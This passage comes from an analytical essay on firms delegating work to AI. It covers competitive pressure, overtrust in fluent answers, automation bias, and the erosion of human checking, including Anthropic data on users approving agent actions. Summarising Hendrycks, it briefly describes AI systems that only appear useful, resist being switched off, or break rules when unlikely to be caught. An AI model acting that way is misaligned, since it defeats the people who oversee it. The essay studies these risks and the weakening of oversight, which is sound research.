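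Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, suggests that competition can lead to the same outcome whichever firm automates first. His *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021) tells the story of a "production web", in which software that started out assisting managers ends up running companies. Firms that hold back fall behind, while automated firms trade with one another too quickly for banks and regulators to keep up. The story ends the same way when Critch retells it with engineers replaced before managers, and again with banks that automate to keep pace. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant, which still gets there if one person wanders off or different people take the lead.

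If Critch is right, restraining a single company achieves little while others face the same pressure. That conclusion holds only if the pressure is strong in nearly every industry and countries with strict rules must relax them or lose business. He also assumes that the software's real objectives differ from what people want. The port example shows that firms can end up worse off even without that assumption. Each firm's software there does what its owner wants, and the harm comes from the systems' combined effects.

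Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that this can happen without anyone intending it. Natural selection requires three conditions: individuals vary, later generations resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI systems plausibly meet all three, because developers build many different systems, base new versions on old ones and copy whatever succeeds. Hendrycks expects useful systems to spread, along with systems that only appear useful, are hard to switch off, or break rules when they are unlikely to be caught. He expects oversight to fade in a similar way. People check the output carefully at first, but after months or years without a correction, the firm removes the checks to save money.

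The three conditions are easy to meet, but they don't determine which traits will spread. Hendrycks gives web browsers as an example of selection outside biology. Internet Explorer lost its users partly because it was slow, unstable and insecure. In that case competition favoured the more reliable product, and users could see the difference every day. His pessimistic conclusion therefore also requires that buyers cannot tell safe systems from those that merely look safe, or that they care more about performance than safety. He argues that the second has been true of AI development so far.

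In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that delegation to AI might be hard to reverse, because economies and states serve people partly out of dependence on their work and taxes, and this dependence weakens as machines take over. They expect firms that insist on strict human oversight to be at a serious disadvantage. Software is also easy to copy, while an expert takes years to train, and the taxes and safety rules that apply to employing people have few equivalents for AI.

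For routine decisions, the most important process is anticipatory disinvestment. Once a firm expects software to take over purchasing, it has less reason to train new buyers, and young people have less reason to learn the job. A few years later the firm needs the software because it can't find buyers, even if the software has turned out worse than expected.

The larger argument holds only if AI can replace people in almost all mental work, so that they cannot move into other jobs as they did after earlier waves of automation. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, objects that they assume uninterrupted technical progress. This is a serious objection to predictions about humanity's fate, but it matters less for the shortage of buyers, because firms stop training people when they expect progress, whether or not it comes.

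### Pressures inside the firm

A firm can also delegate too much when it has no competitors. Suppose a manager replaces ten clerks with software and saves $500,000 a year. Each year, the software has a one in ten chance of a failure that costs the company $10 million. That averages $1 million a year, so the company should keep the clerks. But the saving shows up in the manager's budget within months, while the cost of a failure would probably come out of the legal or customer relations budget. The software also has a 73 per cent chance of running for three years without such a failure, and by then the manager may have been promoted for cutting costs.

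Meanwhile the firm rebuilds its work around the software. It redesigns its forms, gives up office space and loses the people who knew how to handle unusual cases. Suppose the software, counting its failures, turns out to cost $200,000 a year more than the clerks did, but hiring and training a new team would cost $800,000. Going back would take four years to pay for itself, and a manager with annual targets has little reason to propose it, so the firm may well keep a system it would not buy again.

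These pressures add to competition but don't depend on it, so it is hard to tell what caused any particular case. At the software company whose human reviewers fell behind its AI-assisted output, for example, the push came from a target set by the chief technology officer, who may have been responding to rivals or pursuing an internal ambition.

### The case for slow adoption and self-correction

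Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a much calmer view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They distinguish between new AI methods, the products developers build with them, and the adoption of those products. Each moves at its own speed, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the large economic effects to take decades. They also expect people and organisations to stay in control, with a growing share of human work consisting of controlling AI.

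Several things have to happen before a new capability affects the economy. A follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, lists building products, changing how organisations work and dealing with regulation. In his slides on the essay, Narayanan also stresses the gap between models and products, and points out that evaluating a model doesn't show whether a product built on it is useful. The low use of agents in supply chains fits this account, since companies there have to connect old systems before an agent can do much.

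Slow adoption weakens the competitive argument because it gives firms time to learn. A and B had to choose at the same time, but in most markets B can wait a year, see how often A's software blocks the port, and then decide. B loses some sales while it waits, but not many if few customers switch suppliers within a year.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that safety concerns already limit the use of AI where mistakes are serious. A passage quoted in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to them, cites software made by the health records company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Narayanan and Kapoor think failures like this help explain why hospitals are slow to adopt complex models. But the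 example also partly supports their critics, because the software had reached hospitals before its weakness became clear.

The essay's argument about markets is most relevant to the trap. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a summary of the essay, reports that it contrasts aviation and self-driving cars with social media. When an aircraft or a driverless car crashes, people can usually trace the harm to a company, and the law establishes who must pay, so safety can be good for business. The harms of social media are much harder to trace, and competition has done less to reduce them.

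Suppose customers in the port example can see that A's software causes the delays, so that A loses $2 million of profit from customers instead of gaining it. A firm that delegates while its rival stays careful now gets 3 − 2 − 2 = −1, so it stays careful too. If its rival delegates, staying careful brings in enough new customers to cover the damage from the rival's failures, and the firm gets 0 instead of −1. Both firms therefore stay careful without any compensation or agreement. The two sides disagree largely about whether careless delegation wins or loses customers. Customers notice a lower price or a faster quote immediately, but they notice reliability only if failures are frequent enough and they know whom to blame.

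### What happened when firms changed their minds

Some companies have publicly retreated from automation. In 2021 McDonald's began working with IBM on software that took spoken orders at drive-through restaurants. It ended the test in 2024, after trying the system in more than 100 restaurants, though it said it still expected voice ordering to be part of its future. Customers who get the wrong food usually notice within minutes, so the system's mistakes were easy to detect. The company had also kept its staff and ordinary ordering systems, so it could stop the test easily.

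Klarna, a Swedish payments company, went further. In February 2024 it announced that its assistant, built on OpenAI's technology, was doing the work of 700 full-time customer service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna kept the assistant but relied on it less, and began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human. This resembles the problem Christiano describes, because Klarna could count conversations and savings straight away but took longer to recognise the decline in quality.

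Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed its decision fastest. In July 2025 it announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot to answer calls. The bank said the bot had reduced call volumes, but the Finance Sector Union said calls were rising and managers were offering overtime to cope. The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank apologised, admitted it had not properly assessed whether it still needed the jobs, and let the staff stay. The correction came mainly from employees who could see the workload and had a union, rather than from customers who switched banks.

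All of this supports Narayanan and Kapoor. Fear of rivals did not stop any of the companies from retreating within a few years. But their mistakes were easier to correct because the failures affected their own customers, who could complain, and because the companies could still find staff for jobs that many people know how to do. The trap is more likely where the failures harm someone else, as they do at the port, or where the skills have disappeared.

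Public reversals are also an unrepresentative sample. Companies tend to announce them when customers, employees or journalists have already noticed the problem. A firm that regrets replacing its invoice clerks has no reason to say so publicly, and one that finds going back too expensive has no reversal to announce. Christiano also suggests that if society is good at fixing small failures, it may never get a medium-sized one as a warning before a very large one. We would expect much the same record of quick corrections in drive-throughs and call centres whether or not he is right.

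Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite Salesforce, which replaced 4,000 customer support agents with AI agents, and Block, a payments company that cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026. Block's chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said that AI had made many of the jobs unnecessary and predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. Such statements are weak evidence of what the software can do, since a company may blame AI for cuts it wanted to make anyway. But they show how one firm's decision can put pressure on others, because chief executives who haven't made similar cuts may now have to explain why.

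### How to tell a trap from ordinary adoption

Rapid delegation followed by some failures fits both accounts, but they differ in what happens to a firm that restores human checks. At the port, a firm that restores human approval while its rival keeps delegating falls from −1 to −4. In ordinary adoption, a firm that restores checks after a run of failures should do no worse than its rivals and may do better. To tell the accounts apart, researchers could follow firms such as Klarna for several years and compare their costs, complaints and market share with those of competitors that kept fewer staff. The companies' own statements don't provide that comparison.

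Another sign of a trap would be firms refusing to restore checks alone but welcoming a rule that makes everyone restore them. If firms that delegate heavily oppose such a rule, they probably expect to gain from delegation even when their rivals delegate too. Some may oppose it simply because they distrust regulators, so this evidence would be suggestive at best.

Comparing firms with different numbers of competitors is a more direct test. If rivalry drives excessive delegation, firms in crowded markets should check the software's work less than firms with few rivals, for the same task and with equally good software. Monopolies and government agencies should check the most, because they have no competitor to lose customers to. If they remove human checks just as readily, their budgets and who pays for the mistakes are more likely explanations.

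## Why fluent answers are trusted more than they deserve

To tell whether delegation will save money, a firm needs to know how often the AI system makes mistakes on the firm's own work. Measuring that takes time, and many people instead judge a system by how its answers read. This shortcut works fairly well for human colleagues but often fails for language models.

### Why a clear explanation is usually good evidence

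Suppose a warehouse manager is hiring a buyer and asks each candidate how much reserve stock to keep. Someone who has done the job can usually explain it clearly and answer a follow-up question. Someone who hasn't will often hesitate or contradict themselves, because sounding expert is difficult without knowing the subject. If 80 per cent of competent candidates and 20 per cent of incompetent ones explain it well, and half of all candidates are competent, then a good explanation raises the chance that a candidate is competent from 50 to 80 per cent:

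(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

A language model can write a polished paragraph as easily when its answer is wrong as when it is right. If it does so 98 per cent of the time in both cases, polish is no evidence that the answer is right, and a manager who put the chance at 50 per cent before reading the paragraph should leave it there. A manager who reads the paragraph as if a job candidate had written it will raise the estimate to 80 per cent.

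People also respond to how easy something is to read, without reasoning about it. Processing fluency is psychologists' term for how easily someone takes in information. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B" on a white screen. The students more often judged a statement true when it appeared in a highly visible colour, such as blue or red, than in a fainter one, such as yellow. The effect was small, about 0.13 of a standard deviation, compared with roughly half a standard deviation for repeating a statement. Readable handwriting, clear sound and a familiar accent also make information easier to process, according to Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues (2021), in *Metacognitive experiences as information*.

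Experience can change people's habit of treating statements that are easy to process as true. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016), in *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition*, taught participants to associate ease with falsehood instead, and found the habit harder to reverse when the ease came from repetition than when it came from colour contrast. People who use language models might similarly learn to trust fluency less if they find out which answers were wrong.

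However, coloured type is very different from a well-argued paragraph. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes it as plausible that fluent, confident language makes people more willing to accept a model's output, but none of the studies it found tested this directly.

### What users can tell from an answer

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people can judge an answer from the text alone. Each of the 301 participants saw 40 questions with a language model's answers and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers also calculated the model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers, but did not show it to participants.

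Discrimination is how often a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The table shows the results when the models gave their normal explanations.

| Model and questions | Model's own confidence | Users' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 75% | 59% |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 75% | 60% |
| GPT-4o, short answers | 78% | 59% |

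The models' internal probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but the explanations conveyed little of that information to users. Users also overestimated how often the models were right. The researchers chose many questions on which the models were unsure, so only about half of the multiple-choice answers were right. The overestimate would probably be smaller on everyday questions.

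In a second experiment, answers came with a long explanation, a short one, or only a statement of certainty about nine words long. Participants trusted the longer explanations more but were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination was 54 per cent with long explanations and 57 per cent with the bare statement. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing that the text itself leads people to trust answers more than they should.

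Participants were less confident in an answer when it began with "I am not sure". When the researchers selected the cases in which this wording matched the model's confidence, both calibration and discrimination improved. But participants' answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate, because they rarely knew enough to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. A firm with software that flags doubtful answers therefore still needs someone who can do the job in those cases.

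Steyvers and colleagues suggest that models sound too sure partly because developers train them on people's preferences, and people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations. They did not test this, and the three models they studied are now old.

### Adopting wrong answers

A user who overrates an answer may still work out the problem independently. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested whether people do this, using puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

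In the first of three experiments, 121 people worked on seven such puzzles alone, while another 238 could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions, assigned at random, made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and a confident wrong answer to others. People with access to the chatbot consulted it on just over half the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 93 per cent of its right answers and 80 per cent of its wrong ones.

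In Shaw and Nave's experiment, participants without a chatbot solved 45.8 per cent of the puzzles. Participants with one solved 71.0 per cent when it had the right answer and 31.5 per cent when it had the wrong one. The last two figures include puzzles for which participants never opened the chat. Shaw and Nave call the uncritical adoption of AI answers "cognitive surrender".

The name makes the behaviour sound less reasonable than it may have been. If the chatbot was right half the time, participants with access to it averaged about 51 per cent correct, which was still better than people working alone. Anyone who expected the chatbot to solve more of these puzzles than they could had good reason to follow it, and Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be rational. The confidence ratings are more worrying, because access to the chatbot raised average confidence from 65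 to 77 per cent, about twice the gain in accuracy, and confidence did not clearly fall among participants who received more wrong answers.

In the third experiment, some people earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42 per cent of the wrong answers they consulted, compared with 20 per cent in the group without money or feedback. The experiment combined money and feedback, so it can't show which mattered more.

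A related test also measured whether people admit that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people were asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer any question. Text on the internet rarely mentions such details, and the model used in the experiments almost always got them wrong.

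In the first experiment, people with access to AI declined to answer 6 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for people without it. In a later experiment, average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100 with AI, while the share of correct answers fell from 28 to 10 per cent. Paying people for right answers and charging them for wrong ones helped only a little. Even when reminded of the stakes before every question, people with AI declined to answer 8 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for people without it. The effect was just as large when the advice appeared automatically.

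Participants may not have known that the model was weak on films, so they weren't necessarily ignoring obvious warnings. But the result suggests a problem for firms that rely on staff to escalate difficult cases. A clerk who would once have said that an invoice made no sense may now see a plausible explanation on the screen and approve it.

People can learn to distrust an unreliable assistant if they find out it was wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which participants answered 30 reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an adviser, usually a language model. Some models always argued for the right answer and others always for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the reliable model persuaded them 67 per cent of the time and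 the unreliable one 21 per cent. Without that feedback, the unreliable model persuaded them 48 per cent of the time and the reliable one 38 per cent.

Participants mostly trusted the models from the start and lost that trust only after seeing mistakes. A firm that orders too little bottled water sees the mistake within days, when the shelves are empty. But it may never discover that it paid a fraudulent invoice, in which case the clerk who approved the payment will go on trusting the software.

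### From a good email to a bad order

Besides trusting particular answers too much, people make the broader mistake of trusting a system with one job because they have seen it do another well.

Suppose the water supplier writes to say that it now sells only in pallets of 50 cases. An agent drafts a courteous and accurate reply. The buyer reads it in half a minute and finds nothing wrong, so he lets the agent work out the next order too. The warehouse needs 400 cases, which is eight pallets. The order form now counts pallets, but the agent enters 400 instead of 8 and orders 20,000 cases.

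The email was good evidence that the agent could write emails, but little evidence that it would convert units correctly. Inferring one skill from the other would be safer with a human assistant, because people who write careful business letters have usually also learned to check quantities. The buyer also saw the agent succeed at a task that is easy to check, then trusted it with one that is harder to check.

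This kind of generalisation can make a better system more expensive. Suppose the warehouse handles 60 emails and 40 orders a month. A bad email costs $5 and a bad order $500, and the buyer gets 2 per cent of orders wrong. An older system writes emails so clumsily that the buyer never considers giving it the orders, but a newer one writes well enough that the buyer gives it both jobs.

| | Older system | Newer system |
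|---|---|---|
| Emails it gets right | 70% | 95% |
| Orders it would get right | 60% | 90% |
| Who handles orders | Buyer | System |
| Monthly cost of bad emails | $90 | $15 |
| Monthly cost of bad orders | $400 | $2,000 |
| Total cost of mistakes | $490 | $2,015 |

The newer system is better at both jobs, but mistakes cost the firm four times as much. Delegating the orders would have to save $1,525 of the buyer's time each month to make up for it.

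Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, describe this problem mathematically. In words, their measure is

performance in use = sum over all tasks of (share of use given to the task × success at the task)

Ordinary tests fix the share of each kind of task in advance. In practice, people choose which tasks to give a model after seeing some of its work, so the shares depend on the model. Vafa and colleagues prove that even when one model correctly answers every question another does and more, some pattern of human choices makes the more capable model perform worse in use. The only exceptions are models that get everything right or everything wrong. The proof does not establish how often this happens.

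To find out how people generalise about a language model's abilities, researchers collected 18,972 judgements about questions from 79 kinds of task. Each respondent estimated how likely a model was to answer one question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and then revised the estimate or left it alone. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people kept their estimates, so they don't simply assume that a system good at one thing is good at everything. But some of their inferences were wrong in much the same way as the buyer's. For example, after seeing a model calculate an economic quantity correctly, respondents became more confident that it would solve a basic arithmetic problem, but it got that problem wrong.

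Vafa and colleagues then trained a program to predict these judgements and compared the predictions with the performance of eight language models. Their score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher for confidence in right answers and doubt about wrong ones. Wrong answers count for more when the imagined user demands more certainty before using the model. The table shows three of the eight models.

| Confidence the user requires | 50% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
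|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B), a small model | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 was the best of the eight models for users who required 50 or 90 per cent confidence, but the worst for those who required 99 per cent. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can create false confidence where mistakes have serious consequences.

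That is true of their results, but the evidence is weak. At the strictest level, the best and worst models' scores differ by only 0.013, and the scores come from 500 sampled pairs of questions and predicted rather than observed beliefs. The similarity between the models is more striking. At that level, a model's score depends almost entirely on the questions it gets wrong, and the scores imply that people would think even those answers had a roughly 60 per cent chance of being right, whichever model produced them.

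### When people reject algorithms

People don't always trust machines too much. Shaw and Nave cite Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), who found that people often use an algorithm less after seeing it make a mistake (algorithm aversion). They also cite Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), who found that people often prefer an algorithm's judgement to a person's on structured tasks (algorithm appreciation).

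The two findings are compatible, because people in the first case have seen the algorithm fail. The newer experiments fit this explanation. Participants in Jones and colleagues' study trusted the models at first but stopped when feedback showed them mistakes. In Vafa and colleagues' survey, the program predicted that people would revise their estimates 46 per cent of the time after seeing a wrong answer and 32 per cent after a right one.

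Users are therefore most likely to reject a system when its mistakes are visible and they learn of them quickly. They are more likely to keep trusting it when nobody finds out the right answer, or when checking it would take a lot of work. The medical review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to software as its output becomes harder to check. Trust and rejection don't depend only on how good the system is. Users can abandon a very reliable system after one embarrassing mistake, yet keep using a worse one because its mistakes stay hidden.

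Rejecting good advice also leads to worse decisions. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model had a median score of 76 per cent, against 74 per cent for those without, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians with access may have rejected good advice or not known how to ask for it.

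### Professionals and organisations

Most participants in these experiments were students or online volunteers answering questions outside their work. Expertise doesn't fully protect people from such errors, though professionals should be better at spotting them in their own field. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced ones. The suggestions were ratings without persuasive prose, so fluent language can't explain the effect.

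*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* reports that physicians also followed wrong advice from a language model in a randomised trial. But *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial in real clinics that found no sign that doctors simply copied what a chatbot produced. The researchers could not reliably distinguish the notes of doctors who had its help from those of doctors who did not. This is reassuring, although the notes would also look alike if the chatbot had mostly suggested what the doctors would have written anyway.

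All these studies concern individuals, and none observed an organisation deciding what to delegate. A firm could do better than its employees because it can keep records and run trials. Suppose a system gets 4 per cent of orders wrong. An executive who watches it handle 20 orders in a supplier's demonstration has a 44 per cent chance of seeing no mistakes, even if someone checks every order perfectly. A trial of 200 orders would almost certainly include at least one mistake, and on average about eight. The firm can also have an experienced buyer work out the same orders independently, which provides the feedback that individual users often lack.

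An organisation may also misjudge an AI system because the person who buys the software often sees only the demonstration, while the people who see its mistakes work in the warehouse or answer customers' complaints. Klarna was slow to recognise that quality had suffered, but that doesn't show that fluent answers misled its managers, since cost alone could explain why they relied on the AI assistant. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know what evidence managers had when they approved a system, and whether they changed what it was used for once they knew its error rate.

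## How human checking weakens when the machine is usually right

A firm that has measured how often its system makes mistakes may keep someone on to catch those that remain. But people tend to check less well as the machine improves. They find so few errors that looking for them starts to seem pointless, and they get less practice at recognising them. Managers and regulators often treat this human checker as the main safeguard.

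### What automation leaves to people

Psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay about industrial plants and aircraft. She observed that designers automate a process partly because they consider human operators unreliable, but leave those operators the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. In practice, operators have to watch the system and take over when it fails, so they get the rare, difficult cases.

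Taking over from an automated system requires skills that people keep only by using them. A buyer who orders bottled water every week knows which supplier delivers late and how much a hot weekend adds to sales. If software places the orders for two years and then fails during a heatwave, she has to place them herself using knowledge that is two years old. Bainbridge warned that the first people to supervise an automated plant rely on what they learned when they ran it by hand, and that their successors won't have that experience. Operators of the most reliable systems get the least practice, so those systems may need the most spending on training.

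Bainbridge cited research showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. The firm also expects this person to judge the computer's decisions, even though it bought the computer to make them better or faster than that person can. A buyer can check a simple reorder rule by hand, but she can't redo a forecast based on five years of sales from 500 shops, so she can only judge whether it looks plausible.

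For much office work, fading skill is probably a slower and less serious problem than fading attention. A clerk who reviews invoices can usually put a strange one aside until the next day and ask a colleague about it, whereas Bainbridge's operators might have had minutes to respond to an alarm.

### Complacency and automation bias

In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the experiments on attention. They use "complacency" to mean monitoring a machine too little and so missing its failures. It appears mainly when people have other work at the same time. In a typical experiment, participants steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automated system watches the engine gauges. They miss more of the system's failures when its reliability is constant than when it varies.

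Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. It can lead a clerk to pay a fraudulent invoice because the software raised no warning, or to reject a valid one because the software wrongly flagged it as a duplicate. Parasuraman and Manzey trace both complacency and automation bias largely to where people direct their attention. They found that the two problems affect experts as well as beginners. Practice alone did not overcome complacency, and training and instructions did not reliably prevent automation bias.

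People can miss a machine's failure without being careless, because even an ideal supervisor with several jobs would sometimes look away from a reliable machine. Before researchers can call people complacent, they need to establish how often those people should have looked, which is easier to do in a simulator than in an office.

Similar errors occur in real clinics. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of software that wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, from patients' heart tracings. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and a tenth led to unnecessary drugs. Their checking was still useful, because they rejected the wrong reading in the other three quarters.

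Trust can form quickly. The mammogram experiment in which even very experienced radiologists followed wrong suggestions began with ten correct ones. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the researchers did this to make the system credible, then made 12 of the next 40 suggestions wrong.

### One error in 500

Rare errors are harder to find, even for a person who is searching for them without a machine's help. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked participants to look for a tool among pictures of other objects, much as airport staff look for a knife in a suitcase. Participants missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in 100 did.

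Some of those misses may have happened because people answered too quickly. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that people who rarely see a target get into a rhythm of answering "no", and often notice their mistake just after answering. When participants could correct their last answer, most of the extra misses disappeared. But Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) still found frequent misses in harder searches through images of luggage, so haste is only part of the explanation.

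Reading an invoice differs from searching a picture, but a reviewer has similar reasons to stop looking closely. Suppose the machine gets one invoice in 500 wrong and a reviewer handles 100 a day. She meets one error every five working days on average, and more than a third of her weeks contain none. At three minutes per invoice, she reads for 25 hours per error, or about 42 hours per error caught if she catches 60 per cent of them.

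Now suppose an invoice looks slightly odd. Perhaps 80 per cent of wrong invoices look odd, but so do 5 per cent of correct ones. The chance that this one is wrong is

(0.002 × 0.8) / (0.002 × 0.8 + 0.998 × 0.05) ≈ 3%

If the machine got one invoice in ten wrong, the same odd appearance would mean a 64 per cent chance of an error. A sensible reviewer therefore needs much stronger evidence before she stops an invoice from the better machine, and she will let through some errors she would have caught with the worse one, even though her eyesight and knowledge are the same. Whether the higher threshold is a mistake depends on the cost of an error, as in the earlier rule for when review is worthwhile.

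The reviewer also learns little about her own performance. In a year of 250 working days, she sees 25,000 invoices, of which 50 are wrong. The table compares careful reading with a ten-second glance, assuming that the glance catches 10 per cent of errors and that she later hears about one in five of the errors she misses.

| | Careful reading | Glancing |
|---|---|---|
| Reading time per day | 5 hours | 17 minutes |
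| Errors caught in a year | 30 | 5 |
| Errors missed in a year | 20 | 45 |
| Missed errors she hears about | 4 | 9 |

Glancing at invoices saves her more than four and a half hours a day, and she hears about five more mistakes a year. Her manager sees a faster reviewer whose approvals are right 99.8 per cent of the time, compared with 99.9 per cent before. Every good invoice she stops brings an immediate complaint from a supplier or a colleague. Almost all the feedback she gets favours approval, so she can drift towards approving everything without being lazy.

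### What programmers do with an agent

Programming again provides the best evidence from everyday work, because the software logs what people approve and when they step in. Claude Code, an agent made by the AI company Anthropic, originally asked users by default to approve each command before it ran and each file change before it was made. Users could turn on automatic approval.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people approved and interrupted an AI agent's work, mainly from late 2025 to early 2026. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for users with around ten sessions. A turn is the period from when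 the agent starts working until it stops.

The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but the longest turns grew. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, before falling somewhat. The rise was smooth even when new models came out, so better models alone probably don't explain it. Anthropic suggests that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements also contributed.

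Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but in a different way. New users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, and for a skilled programmer it may well be a better use of time. It would also resemble the earlier warehouse example, where a system sends every order but the buyer can watch and cancel.

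The data can't establish that this monitoring works, though, because Anthropic counted interruptions rather than harmful actions that users failed to stop. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or corrections, at 32 per cent. Another 17 per cent of interruptions came because the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. The data also don't show how closely a user who steps in during 9 per cent of turns watched the other 91 per cent.

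The comparison also mixes changes in habit with differences between people. It covers users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by early 2026 was an exceptionally heavy user. Such users may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start.

Agents are unusually easy to supervise in programming, because people can run, test and review code before release. Programming accounted for nearly half of agents' actions on Anthropic's public service for developers, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. Anthropic expects the shift from approving actions to monitoring them to be slower, or to take another form, in fields where checking an answer takes as much expertise as producing it.

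Even in that wider sample, human involvement appeared to fall as tasks became more complex, from 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks to 67 per cent on the most complex. Both figures are upper limits, because the model that classified the records sometimes found human involvement where there was none. Approving each step becomes impractical when a job has hundreds of steps, so people may supervise the longest and hardest jobs least.

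### The permission prompt

When users have to approve each step, they nearly always say yes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 per cent of permission prompts, and describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August 2026 the figure was 97 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

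A high approval rate doesn't prove inattention. If 97 per cent of commands are harmless, a careful user will approve 97 per cent. The contrast with plans, which Claude Code sometimes presents before starting work, is more telling. Anthropic found that users rejected 39 per cent of them. People evidently do push back when they have something worth reading, though we would expect them to reject plans more often anyway, because they can disagree with a plan over taste or priorities, whereas at a prompt they decide only whether one command may run.

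To measure attention directly, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a programming study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Of the testers, 143, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

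That decline fits the invoice example, though it took hours instead of months. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Anthropic doesn't report whether the command's timing was random, and testers who had got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start. The testers also worked in a practice environment, with none of their own code at risk. Anthropic published the result to support replacing most prompts with an automatic check that it sells as part of the product, so an independent replication would be valuable. Still, people protecting their own files would have to be several times more careful than these testers to catch even half of such commands.

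Many users remove the approval prompts themselves. In June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let certain commands run without approval, and nearly all of those rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. If a firm requires approval for every command, its staff may have switched the requirement off.

### Doctors with a faulty adviser

Training might help people resist bad advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 of 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from the language model GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, three of the six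 recommendations contained deliberate errors.

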